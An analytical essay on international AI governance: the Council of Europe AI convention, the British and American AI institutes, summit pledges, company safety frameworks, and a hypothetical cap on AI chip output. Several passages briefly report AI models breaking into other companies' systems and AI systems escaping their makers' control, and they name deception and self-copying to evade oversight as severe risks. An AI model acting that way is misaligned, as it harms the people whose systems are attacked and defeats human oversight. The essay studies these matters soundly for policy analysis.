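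The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) uses the language of obligation throughout, but most of its duties leave governments a great deal of room:

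| Subject | What each party must do | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Address the risks from their AI activities | It may apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures" |
| Risk management | Adopt or maintain measures to identify, prevent and reduce risks | It adjusts the measures to the context and the severity of the risk |
| Bans | Assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses | It decides which uses are unacceptable and need not ban them |
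| Reporting | Report within two years, then periodically | The parties jointly choose the format |
| Oversight | Establish or designate an independent body | The body is its own, not an international one |
| Disputes | Seek a settlement by peaceful means | No court has compulsory authority |

On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the convention is high on obligation but low on precision and delegation. Its reporting and oversight duties still go further than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, since a government that filed no report would clearly be in breach. Parties also cannot opt out of individual duties when they join, apart from one reservation for federal states.

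The phrase "adopt or maintain" recurs in many of the convention's articles and lets a government comply by keeping laws it already has. Stoyanova (2025) notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the official explanatory report goes further on private companies, stating that the duty to address the risks they pose does not necessarily require new legislation and that "voluntary measures" may count. A binding treaty can thus lead to the same voluntary arrangements as the New Delhi Declaration.

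Several exemptions narrow the duties. National defence is outside the treaty. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. Research on AI systems that are not yet available for use is generally exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very powerful model for internal research without the convention requiring its government to intervene. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the broad security exemption and warns that unclear scope could make the law less predictable, a problem made more serious by how much AI development private firms do.

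The convention has no provision on chip production or the amount of computing power firms may use, so a party could double its chip output every year and still comply fully. It also does not mention general-purpose AI.

The early drafts were more demanding. The draft that negotiators published in June 2022 covered AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It also gave individuals specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. Stoyanova found that by July 2023 the negotiators had removed the direct coverage of private actors and most of the specific rights. Critics blamed the United States and other non-members for weakening the text, but the governments' negotiating positions are confidential, so outsiders cannot establish who asked for which changes.

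Before these drafts, a 2020 feasibility study had put forward a *framework convention* as one option. Such a convention sets out broad principles and leaves governments to decide how to apply them. The study gave three reasons for it: detailed duties might be premature, governments would be more willing to be bound by general ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The second reason reflects the trade-off between legal form and depth, since a binding treaty can gain members by requiring less of each.

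Stoyanova cautions against dismissing abstract duties as empty. Courts may use the convention's principles to interpret existing human rights law, and the European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties in this way. This could make the convention more demanding over time. But the effects would mostly concern how AI systems treat people, and it is hard to see how a court could derive a production limit from the convention's principles.

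The convention requires little or no change from the EU. The European Commission (2025) proposed a declaration that the EU would apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act, its main law on AI, and other existing EU law. Joining would therefore place almost no new burden on EU industry, but it would make those laws legally harder to weaken later, just as the chip ceiling in the earlier example became demanding only when orders recovered.

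Unlike the summit declarations, the treaty requires each party to declare how it will cover private companies, so observers can compare their commitments. Norway has said that it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies directly. A government that chose "other appropriate measures" would visibly be committing itself to less. But parties may change their declarations at any time, and those with strong AI laws can make the more demanding choice with little extra effort. Their choices may therefore reflect existing law more than willingness to go further.

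A government that signs the convention becomes a party only once it ratifies the treaty, or consents in an equivalent way, and the treaty enters into force. Guzman and Meyer note that signing a treaty without ratifying it arguably creates a duty not to undermine it, though lawyers dispute what that duty involves. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, eleven Council of Europe members, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay had signed the convention, but no state had ratified it.

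The EU moved towards joining the convention in 2026. The European Parliament gave its consent in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Ministers approved the EU's membership on 21 April through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The convention takes effect a little over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have consented to be bound. The EU counts as one of the five signatories but not as one of the three member states.

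Even then, the convention would be an awkward starting point for a chip agreement. Japan has signed it, and EU membership would cover the Netherlands. South Korea and Taiwan did not take part in the negotiations, so they cannot join until the convention is in force and every existing party agrees to invite them. Only states can be invited, which would be a further obstacle for Taiwan. The preamble allows for later agreements on specific issues, and a separate protocol on chips could in principle bind only the governments that chose to join it. Amending the convention itself would require every party to accept the change, so any one of them could block it.

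## What governments and companies did after the AI summits

A government's later conduct is better evidence of its intentions than its signature, because it can act on even a vague declaration. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments said they would build public expertise on AI, support a shared scientific report and work on thresholds for severe risk. Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety policies by a fixed date. Outsiders can check to some extent whether governments and companies followed through, but it is harder to know what they would have done without the summits.

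### The British and American institutes

At Bletchley, governments listed "developing relevant public sector capability" among the policies they had in mind, and Britain has done the most to develop it. Ministers set up the AI Safety Institute in the month of the summit, building on a taskforce they had created earlier in 2023. They renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, to emphasise crime and national security.

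The British government has continued to fund the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff. The technology department, DSIT (2025), allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even if spread over four years, this would raise the annual budget by half.

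Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit Britain's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The institute also built Inspect, an open-source testing tool that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, several of which had British help.

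But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It regained access after 17 days. The institute's most valuable work evidently depends on the goodwill of a few foreign companies and on their government not objecting. Its budget of £60 million a year is good evidence that Britain wants to know what advanced models can do, but weaker evidence that Britain would limit them.

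The American institute has changed much more. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in May that the Trump administration was planning a new name. The administration soon chose a different one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". In the official announcement, it complained about "censorship and regulations", according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In 2026 the administration renamed the institute again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

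The centre still tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But its duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from its parent agency, NIST. If a summit produced a serious proposal for international limits, the centre's mission could require it to argue against them.

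ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been filling in. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

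The centre has also largely stopped publishing. In a letter released in June, Senator Budd responded to press reports of an order to stop by asking the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). It hasn't stopped entirely. NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out in mid-June, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a new test of chemistry risks from the company Scale AI. The assessment of the Chinese model is useful, but it doesn't show other governments how dangerous American models are.

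NIST (2026) planned to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The stated aims were faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors. The larger budget might look like a stronger commitment to safety to someone who didn't know these aims.

The American government has moved some of the most sensitive testing elsewhere. In June 2026 the president ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models exceed a classified threshold. Developers that take part then let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before giving them to selected partners,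 such as operators of critical infrastructure. The article's main criticism is that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials finalised the tests on 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't released the framework. So the centre's decline doesn't mean that Washington has lost interest in dangerous models. But the programme is voluntary and secret, which makes it a poor signal to anyone abroad, and its timing suggests that hacking worried the administration more than anything it had endorsed at a summit.

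| Late 2026 | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Annual funding | £60 million planned, before the extra £120 million | About $10 million |
| Access to new models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publication | Regular | Mostly halted |
| Stance on foreign regulation | No formal role | Guards against rules it considers burdensome |

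The two governments endorsed the same summit texts and refused the same ones. Nobody could have predicted from those choices that one government's institute would gain money and influence while the other's would lose its director and mostly stop speaking publicly.

### A shared report, but no shared thresholds

Governments have kept their promise to support a joint scientific assessment of AI. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to support further editions. The first full report appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* followed in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. The series has continued even though the summits have changed hosts several times and their declarations now focus far less on danger.

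A government that is reluctant to act can easily support the report, because the report reviews evidence without recommending policies. The report can still make promises easier to check. For example, a minister who wants to know whether companies kept their word can start with the 2026 edition's sources, which include the safety policies that companies published after the Seoul summit and an outside evaluation of those policies.

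The Seoul ministers' other, more ambitious promise was to develop shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) announced that 27 countries and the EU had agreed to do this for the first time. A threshold would define when a model's abilities pose a severe risk unless its developer adds safeguards. The ministers named two kinds of ability that could pose such a risk: helping someone acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. They would develop proposals for discussion before the Paris summit.

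Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out together where risks become severe. This would have been a real step towards limits. If governments had agreed, for example, that a model is too dangerous once it doubles a novice's chance of completing a certain laboratory procedure, a regulator in any of those countries could have tested models for that effect.

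Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains a shared threshold. The change of government in Washington and the new hosts' priorities probably contributed. The science is also difficult, since experts disagree about how to measure such risks. The wording also made the matter easy to drop. The press release described an agreement to develop thresholds, but further down, governments had only "set the ambition" of developing proposals.

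### Refusing in Paris, signing in New Delhi

The United States and the United Kingdom gave different reasons for their positions in Paris. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Axios reported that the American delegation left out the US safety institute.

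If signing had no disadvantages and earned even a little goodwill, the American and British governments should have signed, so they must have seen some disadvantage in signing or some benefit in refusing. Signing might have committed them to language that other governments could cite against them in later negotiations. It might also have annoyed supporters at home or, in Britain's case, an American administration whose goodwill it needed on trade and defence. By refusing, the White House could show American companies that it was on their side.

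For at least some governments, then, the summit declarations are not cheap talk in the strictest sense. But it isn't clear that signing was harder for governments unwilling to act on them. Vance objected to regulation, so an American signature would have fit poorly with his government's policy. Part of Britain's objection was that the text did too little about security, and a government that wanted much stronger limits could have refused for the same reason. Britain may also have just wanted to stay close to Washington, in which case observers could learn very little from its refusal about its views on AI.

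A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi text and its list of voluntary initiatives. These include a collection of successful AI applications for others to copy, a platform for sharing security tools and a playbook on training workers (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The endorsers promise to work towards a shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

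A government could ignore every one of these initiatives without breaking the declaration, because it never agreed to join them. The American administration was still denouncing global governance of AI at the same summit, so it had hardly become more willing to accept limits since Paris. It could endorse this declaration because the text imposed no limits.

### What companies did with a deadline

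The companies' promises in Seoul were easier to check than anything governments signed. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the dangers of its most advanced models and what it will do about them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the deadline as the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The companies also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

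Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The other 60% had done what they promised, and anyone could identify the companies that had not by checking the list of signatories.

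The Chinese companies that didn't publish frameworks may still have considered safety. Seventeen Chinese developers had made separate voluntary commitments to define realistic baselines for risk and to manage it throughout a model's life. A company that had signed these may have cared less about the Seoul commitments. Some Western companies had to do little to comply with the Seoul commitments. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, five months before Seoul, so it only had to keep an existing policy.

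In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the commitments in the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and supported each judgement with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

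They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of these would score 54% overall, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance within the company | 20% | 75% |

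The gap is widest in governance, where companies can most easily borrow practices from other industries. Appointing a senior risk officer or having internal auditors check safety decisions requires no scientific breakthrough. Yet only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The missing thresholds matter most for the strongest promise made in Seoul, that companies would not deploy a model whose risks exceed the threshold. A company that hasn't specified the threshold can decide, when it wants to deploy a model, that the model is below it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and frameworks often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most frameworks also let companies off with the wording that they "may consider" important steps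 such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", the same qualification that governments used at Bletchley. Several defined risk relative to what competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

Companies can also revise their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific in later versions without a clear justification. Some changes may have been sensible responses to new evidence, but most outsiders couldn't tell, because the companies didn't publish a record of what they had changed and why.

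The scores call for some caution. AI risk management is young, and an airline in 1925 would probably have scored badly against today's standards. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had also led the earlier paper that supplied its criteria, and a different group might have weighted them differently. Most importantly, the study graded documents, and a company might run a careful safety programme despite a thin framework or fail to follow an excellent one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies do what their frameworks say. It proposes that independent reviewers check, and reports that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

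Some of these voluntary promises have since gained legal force. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy. Lawyers don't yet know exactly what would count as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to write vague policies, since a promise to do something "as appropriate" is hard to enforce.

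The US federal government still relies on voluntary promises from AI companies. Under President Biden, leading companies agreed to share information about their models with the new AI safety institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing. In September 2026, after several reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact. ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. In Seoul, by contrast, companies agreed to publish a document by a set date, so the public could verify that eight of them missed the deadline.

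### Lasting capacity or a substitute for regulation?

Britain offers the strongest evidence that the summits built something lasting. Three years after Bletchley, the government employs people who can test a new model for dangerous abilities, and some of them have influence at senior levels. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Regulators elsewhere can start from the company frameworks instead of inventing their own. If governments ever agreed on a binding limit, they would need inspectors and shared ways of measuring AI systems, and it takes years to train people and develop tests. None of this expertise covers chip production, however, and a specialist in testing chatbots for knowledge of biological weapons wouldn't know how to audit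 a semiconductor factory.

The opposite case is that summits and institutes let governments look busy while they avoided regulating. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how this happened in Britain. The government responded to the alarm that followed ChatGPT by founding its institute and hosting the summit, but unlike the EU it chose not to regulate the development of advanced models. The government elected in 2024 promised to do so but had not by July 2025. Companies could still decide whether to let the institute test their models.

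Britain's preference for light regulation is older than the summits, though. In a policy paper of July 2022, more than a year before Bletchley, the government asked regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures. The EU took part in every summit and still passed its AI Act. The summits therefore probably did not stop any government that was determined to regulate. They may have made it easier for an undecided government to delay, because ministers could point to the institute when asked what they were doing about AI.

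The security incidents of 2026 have put that position under pressure. In October the British government announced plans to change some legislation and create a new system for responding to AI incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). In a speech on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

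The speech made the danger of AI central to a summit agenda again, after two summits that had given it less attention. But almost any government could endorse the principle that humans should stay in control, even one racing to build the most powerful system. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to accept the wording. Japan, South Korea and the EU are members, but Taiwan is not. None of the four subjects is a limit on production.

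Two of the subjects, incident reporting and independent checks, could commit governments to more than earlier texts did. If the compact required a government to report serious AI incidents within, say, 15 days, others could notice when it failed to report one that later became public. Independent checks would be more demanding still, because someone would need the right to examine models that companies would rather keep private, and Britain's own institute doesn't have that right.

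Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), an article in Business Quarter. A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. His preference fits the suspicion that declarations replace regulation, since a government that doesn't want to legislate can wait indefinitely for an agreement. It could also be sincere, since most of the leading developers are American and a British law that demanded access to their models might lead them to launch elsewhere first. Parliament could avoid this problem with a conditional law, like the one suggested for chip caps, whose more contentious powers would take effect only after other G20 members adopted similar ones.

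## From endorsing principles to accepting limits on chip output

None of the four subjects Burnham proposed for the Manchester Compact would slow chip production. The table compares a hypothetical cap on AI chips with a typical summit pledge, the one governments made at Bletchley to develop national policies on the risks of frontier AI.

| | Bletchley pledge | Cap of 700,000 AI chips a year |
|---|---|---|
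| Who must act? | Each government, as it thinks appropriate | The government, through a law, and every chipmaker on its territory |
| What do others measure? | Nothing in particular | Finished chips above a performance threshold |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Inspectors with access to production records |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, for some officials and research | Chipmakers, their suppliers or their customers |

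A minister can keep the Bletchley pledge by asking officials to write a strategy, but to keep the cap on chip output, the minister would have to make chipmakers turn customers away.

The cost of a cap could fall on chip buyers rather than chipmakers. Suppose a country makes 1 million AI chips a year at a profit of $5,000 each, or $5 billion in total. If it alone cut output to 700,000, its chipmakers' profit would fall to $3.5 billion. But if all the main producers cut output together, scarcity would raise the price. If profit rose to $8,000 per chip, the country's chipmakers would earn $5.6 billion, more than before. Oil producers agree on quotas to raise their profits in the same way.

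A government might therefore accept a shared cap to raise prices, even if it cared little about the dangers of AI. The higher price would also make cheating more tempting, since each extra chip would now earn $8,000. TSMC makes processors that Nvidia designs and sells, so the division of the gains would depend on contracts between companies.

### What the chip economies would give up

Equipment makers would be less likely to benefit from scarcity. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that demand for AI pushed ASML's sales to a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its net profit rose to €5 billion, from €2.1 billion a year earlier. The €5 billion is about €54 million a day, so ASML earned more every two days than Britain plans to spend on its AI Security Institute in a year, excluding the extra money promised in October.

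A cap could hurt ASML badly even if it let chipmakers keep producing at their current level. Suppose chipmakers own 100 machines, of which 10 wear out each year, and want to raise output by 20% next year. They order 10 replacements and 20 more machines. If a cap freezes output, they need only the 10 replacements, and the equipment maker loses two-thirds of its orders. If the cap cuts output by 30%, they have 30 machines too many and order none for three years.

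The real fall would be smaller because ASML's customers also make chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers. But the example shows why the chip states might disagree about the same cap. Taiwan might recover much of its loss through higher prices. The Netherlands and Japan, which sell equipment for new factories, would have more reason to object to a freeze. South Korea's position would depend partly on whether its memory makers could find other buyers.

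These sums show that a government's spending on summits and institutes is weak evidence that it would give up income on this scale. A government might still accept the limits if it feared a catastrophe and thought a few billion euros a year a reasonable price for avoiding one.

### How much a signature should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, provides a way to compare signatures with other acts. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured how many governments would accept a cap.

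Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular government is willing. Willing governments sign a summit declaration 98% of the time and unwilling ones 90% of the time. After the government signs, the chance that it is willing is

(0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.098 / 0.908 ≈ 10.8%.

In a group of 1,000 such governments, 100 would be willing, and 98 of those would sign. But 810 of the 900 unwilling ones would also sign, so only 98 of the 908 signatories would be willing.

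A refusal would change the estimate more than a signature would. Only 2 willing governments and 90 unwilling ones would refuse, so the chance that a refuser is willing is 2 in 92, or about 2.2%. A signature can hardly change the estimate when nearly everyone signs, because the observer already expected it. The effect of a refusal depends heavily on willing governments almost never refusing. If 10% of them refused for reasons like Britain's complaint in Paris about national security, a refusal would not change the estimate at all, because unwilling governments would refuse just as often.

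Now suppose the government does something that 50% of willing governments would do and only 5% of unwilling ones, such as passing a chip cap that will take effect once other producers pass theirs. Among the 1,000 governments, 50 willing and 45 unwilling ones would do it, so the estimate rises to about 53%. Not doing it would be weaker evidence, because half of the willing governments wouldn't do it either, and the estimate would fall to about 5.5%.

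The observer's initial estimate also makes a large difference:

| Initial estimate | After a signature | After a refusal to sign | After the more demanding act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 2.2% | 53% |
| 30% | 31.8% | 7.9% | 81% |

Someone who thinks almost no government would accept a cap on chip output should still doubt that a particular government would, even after it performs the more demanding act. People who disagree about what an act proves may really disagree about how likely the government was to accept a cap in the first place.

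Repeated signatures add little evidence either. Japan and South Korea have endorsed all five summit texts. If each endorsement were independent evidence with the same signing rates, five of them would raise the estimate from 10% to about 14.5%. But a foreign ministry that likes joining international initiatives will probably sign the fifth text for the same reason it signed the first, so the true figure should be closer to 10%.

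### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands and Japan have already restricted what some of their most valuable companies may sell. The United States limited exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and pressed both countries to do the same. They agreed to new restrictions in 2023, and Japan's took effect that July.

The Dutch government published its rules on 30 June 2023. Since September 2023, companies have needed a licence to export certain advanced chipmaking machines from the Netherlands to countries outside the EU (Mayer Brown, *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors*, 2023). The trade minister gave national security as the reason (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). The government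 also called the measure "country-neutral", although it had agreed to the restrictions with China in mind.

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended the licensing requirement to more types of deep ultraviolet lithography machine, an older technology than extreme ultraviolet. It stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that the measure was not an export ban and that officials would decide each application separately. ASML expected no impact, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact* (2024). The extension was therefore a poor test of how much income the government would give up.

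The Dutch export controls do show that the government can do some of the administrative work a chip cap would require. The English translation in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* shows that it identified the machines by their technology or performance. It later revised the list to reflect new technical knowledge. A chip cap would need similar thresholds and updates. The government also made a profitable company ask permission before selling its products.

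But restricting exports to a rival is very different from accepting a limit on one's own industry. If ASML can't sell a machine to a Chinese factory, it may be able to sell it to one in Taiwan or Arizona, especially when demand is at a record. Under a general cap on chips, the factories in Taiwan and Arizona would want fewer machines too. And a government that wants its own side to win an AI race has good reason to deny equipment to its competitors, so a government unwilling to limit its own chip output has at least as much reason to support export controls as a willing one.

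American pressure further weakens export controls as evidence that a government would accept a shared cap. Brookings notes that US rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, so if an ally refuses to impose its own controls, Washington may impose them anyway. Suppose that under this pressure, 80% of governments willing to accept a cap would adopt export controls, along with 60% of unwilling ones. Seeing a government adopt controls would then raise the estimated probability that it is willing from 10% to only about 13%.

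A dispute in late 2026 shows the limits of Dutch cooperation. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American rules or face US restrictions. It would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

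Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands would not be dictated to. If the bill passes, his government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters.

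This resistance could mean that the Dutch government won't give up $9 billion in sales, but its stated complaint is also about who decides. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government called the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales unacceptable between partners. A government might fight a foreign law that singles out its largest company and still accept an agreement that it helped negotiate and that limits everyone. If the Dutch government eventually gives in to Washington, that will be stronger evidence of American power than of Dutch views on AI.

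The argument over servicing does point to a possible way to enforce a cap, because chipmakers depend on the manufacturer to keep these machines running. If a country refused to join a cap and expanded production, the Netherlands could withhold maintenance as well as new machines. This would give Dutch participation more weight than the country's small share of chip production suggests, and other countries would lobby the Dutch government hardest.

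### What Pax Silica is for

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, might look like a natural place to negotiate a chip cap. Japan and South Korea were among the seven countries that signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and the group had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The EU signed in June, after France initially opposed it. Taiwan takes part without signing.

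The declaration is as loosely worded as the summit texts. In the version attached to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), governments mostly recognise, believe, encourage or intend something. They promise to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices, but do not say what the actions are or who judges whether a government has taken them. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the group but reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

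The signatories want to coordinate to protect private investment from "the market distortions of overcapacity" and from dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices. They are worried about excess production by others that undercuts their own companies. ITIF lists expanding "trusted production capacity" among the group's aims, which is close to the opposite of a cap. Still, the passage shows that these governments are comfortable discussing how much an industry produces. Some of them might find a cap easier to accept if its supporters presented it partly as protection against a future glut of chips.

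A second Pax Silica text, which 35 countries had signed by August 2026, gives a clearer idea of its signatories' preferences. It commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This is also cheap talk, and some countries may have signed to please Washington. Still, a government preparing to accept a chip cap would have had some reason not to sign, so signing is slight evidence that a government is unwilling to accept one.

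Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that the Netherlands signed the founding declaration in Washington while its trade minister was there to lobby against the MATCH Act. The minister could do both because the declaration did not oblige the Netherlands to accept any particular export control.

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration aims to protect AI technology and infrastructure, including against unauthorised transfers. It proposes five working groups but does not specify how governments will carry out its commitments. The Netherlands did not sign, perhaps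 because of its dispute with Washington over exports, or perhaps for a more ordinary reason, such as not being invited.

The declaration doesn't name China, but the negotiators evidently had China in mind. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) described it as a message to Beijing days before a planned meeting between the American and Chinese leaders. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle". China makes AI chips, so the other producers would probably want it to join any cap on chip output, but Beijing would find it hard to tell an invitation from Pax Silica apart from an attempt to hold China back.

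The part of Pax Silica most relevant to a cap is a cargo-checking system. In August 2026 the US State Department invited bids to build a platform, starting in Panama, that would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and other shipping records, and use cryptography to verify shipments. In principle, a similar platform could help governments count AI chips crossing borders, but it would miss chips that stayed in the country that made them. A country that made 600,000 chips and exported 400,000 would appear, from customs records alone, to have kept to a cap of 400,000.

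The project is also at an early stage. The State Department spoke of up to $50 million, but the official funding notice showed a total of $0. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by 17 November that anyone had received money or begun work, though it cautions that this doesn't rule out an award. Participating governments want the platform mainly to speed up trusted shipments and catch suspicious ones. A government that joins has agreed to have its cargo checked, which is a smaller concession than letting foreigners see how much its factories make.

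### When one government's willingness depends on the others

A government's willingness to accept a cap depends on what the other producers do, so one could object that it makes little sense to ask simply whether it is willing. South Korea could sensibly reject a cap that excluded China and accept one that included it. The definition of a willing government used so far partly allows for this, since such a government accepts a cap only if the other main producers do too. But governments may disagree about which producers have to join and how many are enough.

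Suppose four countries are considering a cap on chip output. A and B would each accept it if at least two of the others did, while C and D would accept it only if all three others did, so no country will go first. An observer might conclude from their refusals that all four are unwilling to limit chips, although each would accept the cap if all four joined at once.

Suppose D also insists on China joining, and China refuses. D stays out, so C does too. A and B then have only each other, which isn't enough for either, and the agreement collapses. From outside, this looks exactly like the previous case. But if the four governments had published their conditions, everyone would know that A, B and C were ready and that the remaining obstacle was China's refusal.

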